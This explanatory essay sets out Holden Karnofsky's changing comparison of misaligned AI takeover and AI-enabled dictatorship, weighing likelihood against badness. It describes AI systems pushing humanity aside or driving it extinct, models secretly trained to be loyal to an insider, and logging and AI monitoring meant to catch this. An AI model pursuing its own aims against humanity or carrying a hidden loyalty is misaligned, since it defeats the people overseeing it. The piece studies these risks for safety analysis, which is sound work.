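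They also suspect that the series persuades through vivid detail and repeated warnings that its claims sound wild, which can make sceptics feel unimaginative. Each added detail makes a story more gripping but less likely to be true. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he chose the title so that people would know he was saying something crazy and that he should have to defend it, which answers the charge that he hides how large the claim is. The objection about detail has some merit, but it applies less to digital people, because they are one example of a strange future and such a future could happen without them.

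Another critic rejects the label "most important" altogether, arguing that every century shapes those that follow and that each has been the most important so far. On this view, calling this century the most important of all time assumes that progress will stop or that later people will have no choices left to make. Karnofsky's thesis requires that later centuries be unable to undo something this one settles, but they need not be dull, and under true dynamism they could be far more eventful than ours. Later centuries have been able to undo most of what any century did, and without lock-in or extinction they could probably undo most of what this one does too.

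## How Karnofsky weighs a permanent dictatorship against misaligned AI

A society could become permanent under AI that nobody controls, or under a person whose AI is too obedient. Karnofsky has compared these dangers repeatedly since 2021 and has always treated misaligned AI as the more important one. But he now thinks the two are close in importance, and he guesses that a human takeover would be the worse outcome.

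### The 2021 ranking

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky lists four ways the transition to advanced AI could go, from worst to best:

- Misaligned AI systems expand through space in pursuit of their own aims. They push humans aside, or drive them extinct if humans would get in the way.
- Countries or coalitions with very advanced technology race to expand, or fight one another. Karnofsky calls this "Adversarial Technological Maturity".
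- Countries plan ahead and negotiate. Each country, or each person, might get the right to create a certain number of digital people in a certain region of space, under laws that protect their human rights.
- The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out together what they want from the future. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the "Long Reflection".

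In Adversarial Technological Maturity, anyone who delays falls behind. Suppose two countries start with equal numbers of digital people, and each can double its number every month. If one spends a year debating what rights digital people should have while the other makes copies, the first will be outnumbered 4,096 to 1. A government that suspected its rival of planning a permanent regime would also have a reason to attack early, even if it had no wish to rule anyone else. Karnofsky thinks much of the galaxy could end up in a bad state this way, for example under the permanent control of one digital person and that person's copies.

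In 2021 Karnofsky treated permanent dictatorship as one possible result of Adversarial Technological Maturity, which he ranked as the second-worst outcome, after misaligned AI. He added in a footnote that this order could reverse if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

### Caution and competition

People who take what Karnofsky calls the "caution" frame think the worst outcomes would come from developing AI too quickly or carelessly. They might try to build trust between the major powers, or discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research. People who take the "competition" frame care most about who develops advanced AI first. They might try to speed up its development in less authoritarian countries, or at companies whose leaders they trust.

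These actions often work against each other, but the frames can overlap. Someone who cares mainly about caution might want one country to hurry now so that it gains enough of a lead to slow down later. A country could also win the race and use its position to prevent Adversarial Technological Maturity.

Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition. He thought they get excited more easily about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding a disaster caused by sloppy engineering, and that they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. They can also get rich by speeding up a company they favour.

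These are good reasons to distrust enthusiasm for the competition frame, but they do not show that the frame is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends largely on how hard it is to align AI, and experts disagree widely about this. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. He gave serious weight to both frames and said he was unsure which mattered more.

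In a later post, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky says he feels most confident about the broad ideas that it would be bad if AI systems defeated humanity and good if good decision-makers made the key decisions. But it is hard to know who those decision-makers are, since rival companies each say they must build transformative AI first for the good of the world. He suggests putting more trust in companies that are willing to hurt their own chances of leading to lower everyone's risk of catastrophe. This test also applies to his wife's company. It is hard to use because a company that gives up its lead also loses much of its influence over what happens next.

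Karnofsky thinks it is fairly clear that non-authoritarian countries would handle a lead in AI better than authoritarian ones, but he is nervous about efforts to get American policymakers to race. A national AI project might be run with very little caution. Other governments might respond with their own projects, and some could raise the money faster than the United States.

Karnofsky concentrates on misaligned AI in this post partly because he thinks it is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it. He also thinks that wider understanding of the risk would improve the odds, and that people underrate it compared with the simpler worry about who gets powerful AI first. Only the first reason concerns the size of the danger. The others are about where extra effort would do the most good, so they weaken as more people work on the problem.

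### How his view changed

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky disputes the idea that misaligned AI would kill everyone and that aligned AI would solve the problem. He thinks it is unclear whether everyone would die even if misaligned AI took over the world. An AI expanding through the galaxy could leave humans a pleasant life on Earth while giving up very little. It might even have odd reasons to do so, such as suspecting that it was in a simulation where someone was testing how it treated humans.

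He disagrees much more strongly with the idea that alignment would be enough. He says a world of very capable AIs that did exactly what humans wanted would be "very scary", and that he would still work on AI full time. A head of state with terrible values might gain enormous power, and he sees no reason to expect such a person to become nicer after getting richer or uploading their mind. He also worries that people might mistreat digital minds, or create minds that hold fixed beliefs and try to shape the world around them. But he called misalignment the biggest single issue in AI.

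In July 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a human is probably less likely than AI to take over the world, though perhaps not by much. He thought a human takeover would probably be just as bad, and guessed that it would be worse, because humans seem more likely to want others to suffer. He thought many of the people who would like to rule the world are bad people, and that some may be vindictive or enjoy cruelty. He was not very sure of this. He concluded that misalignment is probably still the bigger risk, but that the two risks are close and people in his circles had focused slightly too much on misalignment.

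Since 2021, he has narrowed the gap between the two dangers and changed his mind about which outcome is worse, but he has kept the same order of priority. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Adversarial Technological Maturity includes races and wars that might never produce a dictator, while in 2025 he was talking about people who deliberately seize the world. He does seem to have become more pessimistic about future rulers, though. In *Transformative AI issues* he allowed that a single ruler might let everyone have freedom and wealth because it would require so little sacrifice, but warned that the ruler might instead be a horrible person. By 2025 he was stressing that horrible people are more likely to want that power.

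### Likelihood and badness

Karnofsky can think a dictatorship would be worse and still give priority to misaligned AI, because the importance of a risk also depends on how likely it is. The following numbers are an illustration and are not his. Give a good future a score of 100 and an AI takeover a score of 0, and suppose a dictatorship is half as likely as an AI takeover. If the chance of an AI takeover is *p*, the expected loss from it is 100*p*. The expected loss from a dictatorship with a score of *D* is

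(*p*/2) × (100 − *D*).

The two expected losses are equal only if *D* is −100, as far below zero as a good future is above it. If the dictatorship scores 0, its expected loss is half that of an AI takeover. If it scores −50, its expected loss is three quarters that of a takeover.

*D* is an average over all the people who might end up in charge. If nine out of ten possible dictators were selfish but tolerable and scored 50, the tenth would have to score −1,450 to bring the average down to −100. A ruler who used a galaxy's resources to cause pain might be that much worse than an empty galaxy. If most dictators would be tolerable, the case for treating the two risks as equal depends mainly on a small chance of extreme cruelty, and nobody has good evidence about how small that chance is.

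The score of 0 for an AI takeover is also debatable. If AI spared humanity, as Karnofsky thinks it might, people on Earth could have good lives. That would matter a great deal to anyone alive today, but it would hardly raise the score on a scale that counts the whole galaxy, because humans would have only one planet.

### How a power grab might happen

Karnofsky described two ways a person or small group could use AI to seize control. In the first, a head of state hands the military over to AI, robots and drones much faster than other countries do. This doesn't have to be the leader of the most powerful country, since a more reckless leader might act first. After winning, the ruler could create digital copies of themselves to supervise everyone forever. In the second, AI runs much of the economy and the armed forces, and someone at an AI company, or a hacker who broke into one, has secretly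 trained it to be loyal to them.

A permanent dictatorship and misaligned AI would both remove the protection that comes from needing human helpers, each with a conscience. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Fifty copies of the same AI would probably react similarly, so the chance of a report would be closer to 2%.

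Karnofsky intends his safeguards to restore some of this protection. He wants AI companies to control training so tightly that nobody can change a model without explaining the purpose to someone else and showing them the training data. The rule would apply even to the chief executive, who could not depart from the company's published description of how its AI should behave unless, for example, the board publicly changed the policy.

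Karnofsky would also like AI to refuse to help with power grabs. He is much more hesitant about training it to report or sabotage its users, because it would sometimes act against innocent people, which he thinks would be disastrous. The simplest form of refusal is an AI that won't break the law, but this would be less useful against a head of government who could change the law first. He said he had no plan that would bring the risk of power grabs below 1%, but he had many ideas that could reduce it.

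Similar ideas appear in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026. Karnofsky led the rewrite. For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls on what insiders, "up to and including the company’s CEO", can do. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that conflicts with the public constitution for its models. The logs might reveal that someone had given a model a secret loyalty, but they would help only if another person had the power to act on the discovery.

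Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that relying on an AI's character to prevent power grabs is doomed to fail. He would not want to give AI enough autonomy to leak state secrets. An AI inside a classified system would also rarely know enough about the outside world to tell whether its task was part of a plot. He would rather give strong AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee government. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so they could show it more secrets than they would a person. Barak's objection is convincing against AI whistleblowers but weaker against AI that only refuses obviously illegal orders, since refusal requires much less autonomy and less knowledge of the wider situation.

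### Disagreements about which risk matters more

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. MIRI believes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", because such an AI would very likely pursue goals and those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. If MIRI is right, a would-be dictator who built superintelligence would probably die along with everyone else, so it matters much less who builds it first.

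Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who research concentration of power at Forethought, worry about AI that does obey someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them, that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could get exclusive access to AI that could help them seize power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that power could also become concentrated more gradually. Her interviewer, Qureshi, summarises her view as being that a small elite could end up effectively controlling the world's political and economic decisions without a deliberate coup.

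In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem. The estimate relies heavily on gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government.

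The relative likelihood of the two dangers depends heavily on how hard alignment is. As a rough illustration, suppose that every alignment failure leads to an AI takeover, and that the 23% estimate applies only when alignment succeeds. If an AI takeover has a 95% chance, control by a tiny group has only about a 1% chance. If an AI takeover has a 32% chance, control by a tiny group is about half as likely, and at 19% the two are equally likely. Someone could therefore accept the 23% estimate and still agree with MIRI about priorities.

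Karnofsky is more hopeful than MIRI about alignment because he thinks AIs might do much of the safety research themselves. This requires AI to stay near human level long enough to do the work while people can still control it. Bensinger and colleagues doubt that it will stay there long. They point out that at the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. But research consists of many different tasks, and AI has been improving at them unevenly, so it may stay near human level at research for longer than it did at Go.

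People also disagree about whether human rulers would be cruel or merely selfish. A selfish ruler might still want friends and admirers, and could let billions of people live well without giving up anything important. An AI with no interest in people would lack those motives. But a ruler who wants others to suffer could harm them even if letting them live well required little sacrifice. Human rule could therefore be much better or much worse than rule by misaligned AI. A group of 25 might be safer than one person if its members could restrain the most cruel among them.

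Work on one risk can also make the other worse. Barak notes that restricting advanced AI to governments or trusted companies may reduce some dangers while concentrating power. Similarly, alignment research could give a dictator the obedient AI that a dictatorship needs. On the rough figures above, cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points would raise the chance of control by a tiny group by 2.3 points. If all other futures score 100, this change would do more harm than good only if such control scored below about −335. So the risk of helping a dictator is a poor reason to stop alignment research, unless one expects the rulers to be extraordinarily cruel.

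Tight control of training avoids this trade-off, because it makes it harder for someone to plant a secret loyalty in a model and easier to notice when a model has picked up a dangerous goal by accident. Anthropic plans to keep logs and search them for suspicious behaviour by both its staff and its AI systems.
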